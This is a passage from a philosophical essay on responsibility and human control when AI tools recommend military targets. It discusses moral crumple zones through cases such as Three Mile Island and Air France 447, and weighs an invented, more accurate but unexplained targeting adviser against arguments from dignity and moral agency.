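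If the software relies on an old register, it will recommend the building whether or not there are patients inside, so it does not track the fact that matters most. The officer cannot correct this, because the clinic looks like any other building in the image. She may still feel uneasy and want to wait, but she has no way to delay, so that reason cannot affect the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the operators and the interface as parts of the system, so by their standard the lack of any way to delay is a failure of tracking, however good the software is.

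The death is also hard to trace to her. She knows that people will blame her, but she doesn't know how often the tool misses new clinics. If the commander who imposed the ten-second limit knew that the register was old, the death traces to him. Suppose instead that he trusted an optimistic briefing, while the developers assumed that reviewers would have time to check. Even then, a commander who gives reviewers ten seconds without asking how the tool fails has caused his own ignorance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would find a responsibility gap here, but that seems too quick, as their own example of the drunk driver shows. A gap in blame remains only if he asked the right questions and received honest answers that turned out to be wrong.

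The officer has some responsibility too, because she can refuse. If the targets are buildings that will still be there tomorrow, refusing does little harm, and approving hundreds of them unchecked is a choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should check his working environment before he is locked into it, and that designers must make this possible. The officer could likewise ask before her shift what the scores are based on, and object in writing if nobody can tell her. If her superiors overrule her or threaten to punish her for refusing targets, most of the responsibility becomes theirs.

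Deciding in ten seconds can be reasonable when an attack leaves no more time, as with a missile approaching a ship. In such cases, people make the important decisions earlier, when they test the system and choose where to switch it on.

### The moral crumple zone

After the strike on the clinic, the officer's name would be on the approval. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to a failure, like this officer, often takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

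Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought there was too much water in the reactor, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. No instrument showed them the water level directly, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full. Managers had also ignored trouble with clogged filters. Within two weeks a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on "human error".

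In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic about four minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard. The stall warning had stopped because the computer rejected such extreme readings, and it started again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

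Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. A ministry that classifies targeting software as "advice" creates a similar effect. Because the software never decides, every mistaken strike counts as a human error, even if ten reviewers in a row would have made the same one.

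Matthias and Sparrow worry that nobody will be responsible, but Elish shows that somebody usually gets blamed anyway. Both can be true of the same strike, because an army that can't find anyone clearly responsible may blame the person who launched it.

But the operators and pilots in these cases did make mistakes, and not every reviewer who gets the blame is a crumple zone. Whether a reviewer is one depends on what they could have done with the information, time and authority they had. Finding that out takes time, and Elish thinks crumple zones tend to form just after a widely reported accident. She contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a machine that gave patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer, not the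 technicians.

### A more accurate adviser that gives no reasons

Some people would object to machines in life-and-death decisions even if it were always clear who was responsible and the machines made fewer mistakes. In an invented example, an army reviews 2,000 sites and later learns that 1,000 were rocket stores and 1,000 were civilian buildings. Its staff missed 100 of the stores and mistook 50 of the civilian buildings for stores. A new AI adviser also missed 100 stores but mistook only 20 civilian buildings for stores. It answers "store" or "civilian", and nobody can find out why.

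The argument for following the adviser instead of the staff is that it would prevent 30 mistaken attacks while destroying just as many stores. If each mistaken attack kills ten civilians, that means 300 fewer deaths. A commander who rejects the adviser because she prefers human judgement is accepting those deaths for the sake of that preference. Elish criticises how automation shifts blame, but notes that it has made flying much safer. Nobody has shown that an adviser this good at choosing targets exists, but the argument is about what would follow if one did.

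The harder cases are those in which the staff think a building is civilian and the adviser identifies it as a store. If their errors are independent, this happens with 90 of the 100 stores that the staff missed, and with 2 per cent of the 950 civilian buildings that they judged correctly, which is 19. The adviser is right in

90 ÷ (90 + 19) = 83 per cent

of these disagreements. Suppose that each store left standing leads to three civilian deaths from rockets. Attacking all 109 buildings would kill 190 civilians and prevent 270 deaths. The argument from fewer deaths then supports bombing buildings that the staff believe to be schools and homes, for reasons that nobody can give.

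The argument from dignity opposes this. Some of its supporters, including the Holy See, hold that letting a machine control life and death is wrong however advanced the machine is. When an AI only advises, a person still decides, so the objection must be about how she decides. If the parents of a dead child ask why, the commander can only tell them that the adviser is usually right. That is a reason to trust the adviser, but it doesn't explain why their child's school was attacked.

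Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, also objected to autonomous weapons, arguing that they fail to respect the people they target. A reply with the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the difference between these weapons and accepted ones illusory. A gunner who shells a map square doesn't consider each person in it either. This is a good reply to anyone who objects only to machines, although it might equally be a reason to object to shelling map squares. The people the rockets would kill have dignity too, but many people think it is worse for an army to kill 190 civilians than to fail to stop an enemy from killing 270, and an adviser's accuracy does not settle whether they are right.

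The argument from moral agency is that deciding to kill requires someone who can understand and act on moral reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects a version by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who argue that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to rules and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. A commander who takes only a fact from the adviser can still act for the right reasons herself. But making fewer factual errors does not show that an adviser has better judgement about what the facts justify.

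People may hand over that judgement anyway. Wood and colleagues warn that tools which recommend targets let people offload the decision about who lives or dies, and suggest this may be less of a problem with autonomous weapons. Ringquist and Thompson use Aristotle's term *akrasia*, or weakness of will, for the temptation to take the quick, technically correct answer. They also think an officer who routinely ignored a useful tool would lack prudence.

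Knowing the adviser's reasons also has practical value. The 83 per cent figure holds only if today's buildings resemble those in the test. Without the adviser's reasons, nobody can tell whether it has recognised rocket crates or just something that often appears near them, as an image classifier might identify a wolf by the snow behind it. If staff point to a playground, the commander can examine that evidence herself. In an unusual case, she may be right to trust them more than the adviser's record suggests.

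The decision is easier in the reverse case, when the staff identify a store and the adviser answers "civilian". Under the same assumptions, 90 of these buildings are real stores and 49 are civilian. Calling off all 139 attacks would spare 490 civilians and allow 270 deaths from rockets. The arguments from dignity and from fewer deaths both support calling off the attacks, so a commander can let an adviser that gives no reasons stop an attack without also letting it overrule staff who think that a building is a school.
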